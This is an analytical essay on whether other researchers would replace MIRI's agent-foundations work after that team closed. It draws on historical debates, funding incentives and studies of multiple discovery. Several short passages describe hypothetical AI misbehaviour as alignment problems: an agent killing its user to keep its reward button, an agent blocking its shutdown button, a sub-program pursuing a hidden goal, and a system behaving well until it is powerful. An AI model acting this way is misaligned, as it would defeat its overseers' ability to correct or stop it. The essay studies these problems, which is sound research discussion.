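# Would agent-foundations research on AI alignment be done by others if one organisation stopped?

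## What is agent-foundations research, and what would it mean for others to do it?

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that reliably pursue goals people would endorse. Agent foundations is a small branch of it, in which researchers look for precise definitions and theorems about agents, things that form beliefs about the world and choose actions to reach goals. They hope that understanding how agents in general reason, decide, trust and change themselves will improve the chance of building a very capable one that does what it should. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long based in Berkeley, California, set out the programme and for years paid for most of it. In June 2024 it closed its agent-foundations team. How much that mattered, and how much a donor should have given to prevent it, depends on how much of the work others would do instead.

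Day to day, the work looks more like mathematics than like the rest of AI research. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems. He plans no experiments, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. His model is Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is in a 1936 paper, without any laboratory work. A commenter on his post objects that humans and present AI systems are both agents of a sort, and that nobody should trust a theory of future agents that does not apply to either. This objection is about whether the research is worth doing, so researchers who share it are unlikely to take up the work.

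### Four problems for an agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, watching the screen and pressing buttons, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot picture all of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

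Existing theories of rational choice mostly describe Alexei. The best known is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it has observed. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the weighted programs. Under some assumptions, AIXI does well in any environment that a computer could simulate. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear account of Emmy, and they divide what is missing into four problems.

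Decision theory studies how such an agent should choose. In one example, Emmy cares only about money and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The usual method is to work out what would follow from each action and take the one with the better result. But if Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, her probability of taking the five, P(A), is zero, and the formula for what would happen if she took it, P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0.

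An agent that reasons by formal proof can choose wrongly as well as get stuck. Suppose it can take either five dollars or ten, and its program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Now let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P had a proof, a long enough search would find it, and the agent would take the five. The first half of P would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P (□(□P → P) → □P). So the proof exists,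 the agent finds it and takes the five dollars, and further reasoning won't correct the error.

The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent a world that is larger than the agent and contains it. If the agent maps a road still under construction, and the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, no map it draws can be accurate. Even without such builders, standard probability theory tends to assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent starts with, and an agent smaller than its world can't hold even one complete hypothesis about it.

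Robust delegation is about handing a goal to something more capable than yourself, which might be a successor, a machine or your own later self. A driver going to an unfamiliar city plans the route but not every step, and trusts herself to work out the rest when she arrives. Nobody has a general theory that justifies this trust, and it is harder to justify for people who build a machine cleverer than themselves. By Löb's theorem, an agent is inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning. An agent that trusts its future self without a reason can put a task off forever, because it can always do it later.

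Subsystem alignment concerns conflict between an agent and its own parts. An agent that builds houses might create a sub-agent to handle the stairs, and if that sub-agent cares only about stairs, it will press for stairs at the expense of the house. Such a conflict can also arise by accident. Machine-learning engineers search a very large space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the search can turn up a program that pursues its own goal. Pursuing that goal coincided with a high score during the search but may not afterwards.

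### The narrow sense and the broad sense

The phrase "agent foundations" started as part of the title of a research plan. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the plan with six supporting papers, and MIRI gave it its current title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second plan. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) covers realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet settled) and how to trust a cleverer reasoner. It also covers agents that let their makers correct them and how a machine could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein compare their aim to Claude Shannon's 1950 work on chess, which described perfect play in terms of trees of moves. No computer could search the full tree, but without the idea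 of one it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

This plan is the narrow sense of the term. *Embedded Agency* belongs with it, since Demski and Garrabrant call their four problems largely a refactoring of the 2014 list. Soares and Fallenstein say that one of their tests for choosing a problem was that it be "uncrowded", so the narrow list consists of problems that few other people were working on in 2014. They left out program verification (proving that software does what its specification requires), which they considered crucial, because a lively community was already working on it.

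In the broad sense, agent foundations is any basic theory of agency. Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott use the term in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They explicitly mean more than the older MIRI style rooted in logic and decision theory, and they want to bring in established academics from fields such as complexity science and information theory. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* (2025) says the field still has no settled definition.

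Whether others would do agent-foundations research can depend on which of the two senses we use. Suppose everyone working on the Löbian problem of self-trust gave it up, and in the same year a dozen information theorists began trying to define what makes a physical system an agent. The field would be doing well in the broad sense but would have lost one of its central problems in the narrow sense. Two people could therefore agree about who is working on what and still disagree about whether anyone has replaced MIRI.

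### MIRI's research up to 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in the subject, and made agent foundations its main focus in 2013.

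For about three years, agent foundations was largely MIRI's only research agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take about half of the researchers' time. By the following spring, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff expected artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what human minds can do) sooner than before. MIRI then moved its main effort to a new line of work that involved more engineering, while agent foundations continued alongside. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the new work as building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test ideas for a transparent alternative to today's machine learning. MIRI said one attraction of this work was that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas the older research had only ever sped up by adding a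 "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the engineering push had "largely failed". He meant the directions begun in 2017, not agent foundations. The same update lists two pieces of basic theory as the most interesting public work of the year: Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. Even so, MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication, having concluded that technical research, including its own, was moving far too slowly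 to prevent a catastrophe.

The closure of MIRI's agent-foundations team in 2024 is therefore an imperfect test of whether others would do the research. Agent foundations had not been MIRI's main effort for seven years, so other people had already had plenty of time to enter the field or leave it. MIRI spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, but that covered everything it did, so it doesn't show how much agent-foundations research stopped. Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone has since repeated research that MIRI never published.

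### From a surgeon's job to a theorem

The idea of replaceability comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its standard example appears in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd asks the reader to imagine becoming a surgeon and performing 100 life-saving operations. If you had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and most of those patients would have lived anyway. If the other surgeon would have saved 95 of them, your counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with you and what would have happened without you, is five lives. Discussions on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, apply the same idea to donations by asking whether someone else would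 have filled the charity's funding gap.

Todd wrote the piece largely to warn people off the replaceability argument. He points out that employers often cannot find anyone else at the salary on offer, and that the person they do hire is usually the best candidate, perhaps by a wide margin. The runner-up then does something useful elsewhere. Replaceability shows only that your real impact is smaller than it looks, and half of a large impact is still large. He worried that the simple version of the argument had put people off jobs where they were badly needed, and he apologised for it.

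Research differs from the surgeon's case more than these corrections suggest. A hospital that loses a surgeon still has an operating theatre, a salary to pay and a queue of patients, so it advertises for a replacement. When an organisation closes a research team, the posts usually disappear too, so there may be no job for anyone else to apply for. Even with funding, there may be few people who could do the work if MIRI was right about the sort of mathematician it needed. A substitute may also be less able, or may prefer to work on a neighbouring problem.

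Theorems also differ from operations in a way that makes it easier for others to replace a researcher's work. Each patient needs a separate operation, but a theorem needs proving only once, and then everyone can use it, whoever proved it. So the main question is when somebody else would have done the work, not whether. Carl Shulman makes this point about Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yielding wheat helped end famines in South Asia. Shulman argues that others would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries, so Borlaug's contribution was to make those crops available some years earlier. The benefit of getting a result early can still be very large. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009, so ending it a year earlier would save roughly that many lives, and ending it a day earlier would save about 2,139.

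When a group stops, then, a result it would have produced can meet one of four fates.

- Someone else produces the same result on time, most likely because they were already working on it. The world loses almost nothing.
- Someone else produces the same result late. The loss is whatever people would have done with it in the meantime. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the case of oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley, independently, in 1774. Chemistry without Scheele would have waited about two years.
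- Someone produces a different result that serves the same purpose. In Shulman's example, fertiliser and other farming methods would have captured part of the benefit of Borlaug's wheat even if nobody had bred it.
- Nobody produces anything that does the job. John Wentworth, in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, calls a discovery "singular" when nobody else was anywhere close to making it. If nobody comes close later either, the result never arrives.

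The harm from delay depends on the subject. With malaria, each day of delay does about as much harm as the day before. Alignment researchers mostly think they are working to a deadline, because a theorem about trustworthy successors is of little use once someone has built an untrustworthy one. MIRI gave this as a reason for dropping its 2017 research directions, which it thought might have succeeded, but too slowly. If the deadline is real, a year's delay may matter very little when the result still arrives in time, but a result that arrives a year after the deadline is worth about nothing. An estimate of replaceability therefore has to include when others would do the work, as well as who would do it.

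Substitution by a different result is the hardest of the four to judge, because it depends on what the original result was for. Vaccines and bed nets both prevent malaria, so they can be compared by counting cases. The purpose of agent foundations is vaguer. MIRI calls it "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense, and Demski and Garrabrant say that in most cases they are not trying to link a given problem to a particular way in which an AI system might fail. If engineers learned to look inside a trained system and spot a hidden sub-goal directly, a theorem about sub-agents might become unnecessary. The engineers might also be left unsure what they were looking for. Reasonable people will disagree about this, so their estimates of replaceability will differ.

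### Who was there already, and who came because the group left

A group may be replaceable because other people are working on the same problems anyway (background effort), or because people would take up the work if the group stopped. Those who take it up might be former members now working elsewhere, newcomers who have noticed a gap, or researchers whom a funder now supports with the money it used to give the group.

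Counting the people who work on a group's problems after it closes can overstate how much of its effort others have replaced. For example, a group of five full-time researchers might close when three people elsewhere are working on the same problems, and a year later five people elsewhere are doing so. Three of those five were already there and would have carried on regardless. If the field was growing and one of the two newcomers would have joined anyway, only one joined because the group closed. The replacement fraction, the share of the group's effort that people make up because it stopped, is then one fifth.

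Background effort also matters while the group is still running. If the three outsiders would have proved a theorem next year, the group that proves it this year has brought the result forward by a year, however few people would take over if the group closed. Any formula for the loss from a closure needs separate terms for background effort and for the work others would take over.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because a group affects how much work others do. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and a research associate of MIRI, wrote a paper with three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on how agents can manipulate their own learning. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, was mentoring two newcomers to AI safety, each of whom published work as a result. Some of what looked like outside work existed partly because of MIRI, and such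 work may shrink when a group like it closes. But 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* warns that a new project may keep someone else from setting up a better version of it, so closing a project could also make room for a better one.

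## What reasons are there to expect others to do the work, or not to?

People were arguing about this before agent foundations had a name. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In October 2013 he met MIRI's leaders to argue about strategy, and brought two scientists who shared his doubts: Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics postdoc there who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Near the start of the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says MIRI exists because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, and he did not expect that to change. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said he had turned to technical research partly because "no one else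 will" do it.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This was the core of the narrow programme: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-trust. All these people were predicting, among other things, what others would do, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

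### Money and credit

Some effective altruists argue on economic grounds that others would not replace this work. Companies pay for safety research when an unsafe product won't sell. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a cleaning robot trained to minimise dust, which might throw out valuables because they were dusty, or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its maker has to solve a small alignment problem before it can sell one. A theorem about agents in general wouldn't improve this year's robot, and if it ever became useful, every competitor could use it free. On this argument, companies will do plenty of safety research but little work on agent foundations.

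According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems and that researchers can do it in the same way as any other machine learning. If he was right, the companies' neglect of agent foundations does little harm. Whether or not he was right, a research leader with this view is unlikely to hire replacements for MIRI's logicians.

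Most pure mathematics has no customers either, but mathematicians still do it because universities pay them. The lack of customers shows only that replacement researchers would have to work at universities or be funded by donations.

In universities, the difficulty is that a young academic could do good work on agent foundations and get little credit for it. She needs papers that people in her own discipline will recognise, and agent foundations is partly mathematics, partly philosophy and partly computer science. Dewey described a similar case. After talking to the few philosophers he knew who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously, he was fairly sure that it was a very significant advance, but it had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than such an advance should have had. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication, since MIRI was outside the academic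 system and its researchers did not write like academics.

Karnofsky described the same obstacle as a lack of "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it matters. He said that academics work brilliantly on a problem once they have it, but choose it more or less at random. This gave him some hope, because if people choose problems for reasons other than importance, a field that became respectable could attract them for those reasons. Steinhardt also thought the obstacle could be removed. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, he said that cultural distance might keep researchers away more than the length of MIRI's argument did. He would have started the argument from badly engineered systems and the need to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had already drafted such a pitch, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", and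 told him that not everyone liked the framing.

A professor with a permanent post can ignore most of these pressures. This is a good reason to expect an occasional result from somebody who happens to know the right mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect a team working full time on self-trust.

### Skill and interest in the same person

Yudkowsky argued at the 2013 meeting that progress took a rare combination of skills, and he could not describe those skills well enough to write exercises for them. He kept seeing people invent theories of safe AI without asking how those theories would fail, a question that computer security experts ask routinely. For instance, few people who looked at AIXI noticed that it would kill its user to keep control of its reward button. If he was right, outsiders would mostly fail even if they tried.

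Karnofsky thought these people had not tried very hard because they didn't take the subject seriously. In his view, people who consider a subject casually before it becomes a field say foolish things about it, and they reason much better once the field has some standing. Amodei added that the argument for a special skill was circular, because all the evidence for that skill came from the field whose worth was in dispute.

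Yudkowsky said he would believe that others could acquire the skill when he saw it happen, and he named Benja Fallenstein, who had been working on the problem for many weeks, as a candidate. By the end of the following year, Fallenstein was a co-author of MIRI's research agenda. So others could learn the skill, but Fallenstein learned it in contact with MIRI, which makes the case weak evidence about whether anyone would learn it without such a group.

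Opinions differ about what skill the work requires. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) puts it at roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, and Wentworth says he has found no substitute for years of technical study. There are many physics postdocs, so if he is right, interest must be scarcer than ability. A French organiser who replied to him had tried recruiting for raw ability, with a symposium for mathematics-olympiad medallists and students of the École normale supérieure. In his experience, the people who stayed in the field were the motivated ones, not the top students. A researcher whom MIRI used to pay agrees with Wentworth about the level of ability but not about physics. That researcher's own programme has room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on nearly concrete problems, even if they add little to the philosophy. This suggests that others could take over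 proving theorems more easily than deciding which theorems to look for.

### Why a gap might stay open

Even people with the skill and the interest may not stay. Wentworth's explanation is that funders, like everyone else, can easily see whether research has produced something but can't easily measure whether it makes catastrophe less likely. He imagines two new researchers. One spends a few months on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its sensors may be giving a false picture. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy. The other works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some small results, and carries on with his funders' support. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that yield results, whether or not the results matter.

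He also thinks that when newcomers glimpse the hard version of a problem, they see nowhere to begin, so they switch to an easier version and justify the choice afterwards. At AI companies, a chief executive who wants to win a race will also prefer the safety adviser whose theory allows racing.

If Wentworth is right, others won't replace a team that closes, because people who take up the work later leave it. The leading group's departure may also discourage others from trying. The researcher formerly on MIRI's payroll thinks that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed.

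A hostile review of Wentworth's post objects that much of what he complains about is sensible prioritising, since people ought to work where they can make progress. The reviewer also says that the alignment field, including many agent-foundations approaches, has grown every year. Wentworth concedes that his model leaves open whether the easy problems are the right ones. Whether researchers have good reasons for leaving the hard problems hardly affects whether others would do the work, because they have left either way. The field's growth matters more, and Wentworth himself says that many people at ILIAD, a theory conference he admires, could see ways into the hard problems and were making progress. The drift he describes is among researchers who can't see a way in. It wouldn't affect a complexity theorist who can, though the problems she works on may be some way from MIRI's old ones.

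### Leech's count of the academics

In 2020, however, Gavin Leech argued that people who worry about AI safety overlook the academics whose ordinary research already helps, and he tried to estimate how much those academics contribute.

He began with the dedicated field, meaning groups such as MIRI, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Different lists gave very different sizes. Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, since late 2018, and he knew 37 of them to be full-time. A review of the work published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. He then estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and took the relevant share of their work to be

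(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the fraction of capability research that also makes present systems safer, and SL is the fraction of research on present safety that also helps to align much more powerful systems. He counted each unit of this academic work as a fifth of a unit of dedicated work, and still concluded that academics might contribute about as much as the dedicated field. He regarded the estimate as conservative because it left out industry, other disciplines and the university institutes best known for AI safety, but he told readers not to trust the averages his model produced.

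If an academic's work is worth a fifth as much as a dedicated researcher's, it takes only 550 academics, about 0.6 per cent of those Leech counted, to match 110 dedicated researchers. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how heavily academic work is discounted. One commenter was unsure how much less useful research becomes when its author doesn't know what it is for. For embedded agency, he could believe a loss of 10 per cent, but would not have been very surprised by 98. At 98 per cent, it takes 5,500 academics to match the same 110 people, or between 5 and 7 per cent of the academic field. Another commenter guessed that the dedicated field did about 70 per cent of the work by value. He pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and two from the dedicated field in a single year that seemed more important.

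Agent foundations is also a poor fit for the model. Leech drew his examples of relevant research from machine learning, robotics and game theory. He acknowledged in the discussion that plenty of work in one area makes up for a gap in another only if the two are substitutes. If a safe system needs both resistance to unusual inputs and a theory of trustworthy successors, more papers on the first will not supply the second. Moreover, he estimated background effort, which adds nothing to the replacement fraction. He did note that several models in the style of agent foundations had come from universities, and cases of independent discovery are better evidence than a headcount of whether others would do the work.

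### Would a clear statement of the problems bring people in?

In MIRI's (2014) list of disagreements from the strategy meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei argued that MIRI could simply describe its problems in English, because academics learn to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before he could hand it to anyone. This was why MIRI had put so much effort into the Löbian obstacle to self-trust. He told the meeting that the obstacle might never get in the way of building an AI, but he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

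Yudkowsky then posed a problem to the meeting in English: describe an agent that can rewrite itself and still keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt was mildly surprised that known techniques had not solved it. He proposed a program that reads a digit every thousand steps or so and halts if the digit is a one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine running the mind, and that the mind would build itself another machine without it. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that maximises its utility subject to always obeying the shutdown signal. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would block your hand from reaching the button. Steinhardt agreed, and said he would not work on the full problem yet because several other problems came first.

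A capable computer scientist, given a description of the problem in English, twice offered a solution to a different problem, but he understood the real one by the end of a single conversation. Both sides could cite this as some evidence for their view.

By 2017, Dewey reported, researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, were publishing on two of MIRI's topics, how to specify what people value and how to build systems that let people correct them. Highly reliable agent design had attracted few such researchers, although it included the Löbian obstacle. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers. The reviewers generally described the papers accurately, and some thought the work novel and impressive in several cases, but the reviews left Open Philanthropy tentatively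 doubtful that the research would do much to reduce the risk. MIRI's clear explanations don't seem to have brought many people into the field, because readers could understand a problem and still not think it important.

### Would the builders meet the problems anyway?

If agent foundations deals with real obstacles, the people building advanced AI should run into them, and will have the money and motive to remove them. Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that developers might remove them without noticing. Programmers judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If "intelligent" means doing what its makers want, then making a system intelligent also provides some of the safety. He also expected AI to arrive first as a tool, much as Google Maps suggests a route but the user does the driving.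 A sufficiently good tool could help so much with the theory of safe agents that all earlier work on it would become moot.

At the 2013 meeting he went further and argued that the problem was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained, and that solving it would need both better tools and a research field like string theory. On that view, little would be lost if a small group stopped early.

Yudkowsky answered that development might go so fast that there would be no time left to use the tools once they were much better, and that a tool able to help with such problems might not be safe. Soares, replying to Dewey four years later, argued that a foundational mistake discovered late may be hard to fix because everything else rests on it. His example was a small decision that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text, which was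 still causing security flaws decades later.

Dewey thought that if a lack of theory did leave people exposed to unforeseen dangers, some of those dangers would probably show up in weaker systems first, and researchers who cared about alignment would notice and go back to the theory. He allowed for exceptions, mainly a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. So whether the builders can replace the theorists depends on how much warning they get and how much time they have after it.

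### How the forecasts have turned out

Amodei suggested in 2013 that a moment might come when people agreed that advanced AI was near, and that everyone would then take its safety seriously. Yudkowsky was sceptical. That moment came about a decade later, with large language models. Amodei and Karnofsky were right that many people would come to care about AI safety, and there were more of them than Yudkowsky expected. But most of the newcomers worked on language models, and the mathematical study of idealised agents, which had been nearly all of AI safety, became a small part of it. Yudkowsky's doubts about who would take up MIRI's own problems have therefore held up fairly well.

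Steinhardt said at the same meeting that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. When Yudkowsky said that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right. Neural networks became the dominant approach, and this affected who joined the field, because there was much more work on them for engineers than for logicians.

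Dewey preferred an alternative to MIRI's programme in which systems learn to reason from human examples and human approval. He expected it to suit the AI systems people would actually build, and companies now routinely train their language models this way. He also judged that AI researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect highly reliable agent design than other alignment work. Researchers have since drifted towards language models, which supports his judgement about researchers.

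Early chatbots were the kind of tool Karnofsky had described, answering questions and leaving users to act, but companies soon turned the same models into agents. He had supposed that a programmer who did this with a very powerful system would be defying conventional wisdom about safety. His forecast that MIRI's theory would prove irrelevant is harder to assess, because the theory was meant for systems more capable than any that exist.

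### What if the work isn't worth replacing?

A sceptic can grant that nobody else would do this research and still think little would be lost. Karnofsky thought it over 90 per cent likely that MIRI's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He wrote that being the only organisation working on a cause was no good reason to support it, and advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money aside in a fund and wait for something better.

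Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that highly reliable agent design would help significantly if it matured and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent to account for the other research. His main reason for doubt was a lack of precedent. He could find no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or fix a real one. The closest example was AIXI, but he could report only that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes better showed what basic theory can do.

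This objection is about the value of the work and doesn't affect how much of it others would replace. If a group's work is worth V and others would replace a fraction r of it, closing the group loses V(1 − r). For any given V, the loss at r = 0.2 is four times the loss at r = 0.8. If V is close to zero, so is the loss, and V could even be negative. Karnofsky thought that if MIRI's theory affected the risk of extinction at all, it would raise that risk by encouraging people to build agents. Anyone who agrees with him should hope that r is low.

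In practice, it is hard to estimate whether others would do the work separately from whether the work is worthwhile, because researchers avoid work they think is worthless. If nobody else would take up a problem, a donor's gift would change more, but it also means that many informed people have looked at the problem and chosen not to work on it. How much their choice should count against the work depends on their reasons. Dewey took AI researchers' indifference as real evidence against the programme, because the reviewers had understood the papers and his own technical advisers, who took alignment seriously, agreed with them. He did not treat philosophers' indifference the same way, because the few who had looked closely at the decision theory thought well of it.

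He was keen to see some of the work continue because he thought it had a 10 per cent chance of being very helpful and that others were likely to neglect the area. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether the approach applied to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to discover it and change their minds.

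## Have agent-foundations results been found independently elsewhere?

When two people make the same discovery without knowing about each other, science would have had it even if one of them had done something else. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, and found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. In mathematics, Whitty (2014) mentions three well-known twentieth-century theorems that people discovered at nearly the same time on both sides of the Atlantic, including Cook's theorem, on which much of the theory of computational difficulty rests.

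Robert Merton, another sociologist, took the idea furthest. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery made by only one person (a singleton) is the exception that needs explaining. Merton explained singletons, in the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, by arguing that one person made the discovery first and forestalled the rest. He took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, since people who expect no rivals have little reason to hurry. When a discovery stayed hidden, as many of Henry Cavendish's did until after his death, others made it again.

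Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test this on a large scale. They examined 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old. They treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as multiple discoveries, and concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery, and no study of published papers can count the breakthroughs that nobody made.

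In 2024 Wentworth asked on LessWrong, a discussion site, for examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, because he could find no list of them. His post, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, suggested Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas, and nobody seemed to have come much closer in between. A participant replied that it is hard to verify that nobody else was close to a discovery. Shannon's field may have been ready for the theory, and his publication may have denied any rivals the chance to publish it themselves. A long period of neglect is better evidence, as with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which others rediscovered only after about 30 years. But hardly anyone used Mendel's laws during those years, so he made little difference to biology despite being far ahead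 of everyone else.

### Why the lists mislead about a small field

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that a list of independent discoveries shows that they happen, but measuring how often requires counting discoveries made only once too. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened on their current project. If those projects were about half finished, the rate is roughly 2.5 per cent per project. In structural biology, where duplicates are easy to find because researchers deposit nearly every protein structure they solve in a shared database, the figure was 2.9 per cent for 1999 to 2017.

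Clancy uses these rates to estimate the chance that an idea dropped by one researcher goes unpublished. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. Important ideas attract more researchers, and at 10 per cent a year the chance that the idea is still unpublished falls to 12 per cent. The ideas most likely to go unpublished are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people look for them. If agent foundations is important, it probably belongs in this group, since few academics had taken up its core problems by 2017.

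Merton thought that whether a discovery was inevitable depended on how many people were looking for it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If funders kept cutting the number of people working on the problem, he wrote, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

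Merton modelled the number of people who make a given discovery with a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used for rare, independent events. If on average m other people would find a result within some period, the chance that nobody else finds it is e^(−m). That is about 5 per cent when m = 3 and about 90 per cent when m = 0.1. Li and colleagues found that the actual numbers of independent finders don't fit a single Poisson distribution, because a few discoveries have a great many finders. An average from chemistry or molecular biology is therefore a poor guide to a field with a few dozen people in it. Soares and Fallenstein also chose MIRI's problems partly because few others were working on them, which should make m lower still.

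Even a large field can go without a result for decades. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who was likely to know about it. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

Once a group has published a theorem, others have little reason to discover it again, so a lack of later rediscoveries doesn't show that they couldn't have found it themselves. MIRI's results are therefore best compared with earlier work and with work by people who didn't yet know about those results.

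### Cooperation by mutual proof

The result with the most extensive history elsewhere concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player scores higher by defecting, so both defect and get 1 point instead of 3. Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing.

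In the 1980s, the economist R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard separately described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Writing such a program in full, as Howard did, is not trivial, because it has to recognise its own code without being given a labelled copy.

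Tennenholtz (2004) arrived at the same program in *Program Equilibrium* and proved more about it. If both players submit CliqueBot, neither gains by switching, because any change makes the two texts differ, the other program then defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 3. Tennenholtz then extended this to any game with finitely many players and moves. If each player expects at least as much from an outcome as he would get if all the others set out to punish him, some set of programs will produce that outcome, and no player will want to submit a different program. Economists already knew similar theorems for repeated games, but Tennenholtz needed only one round.

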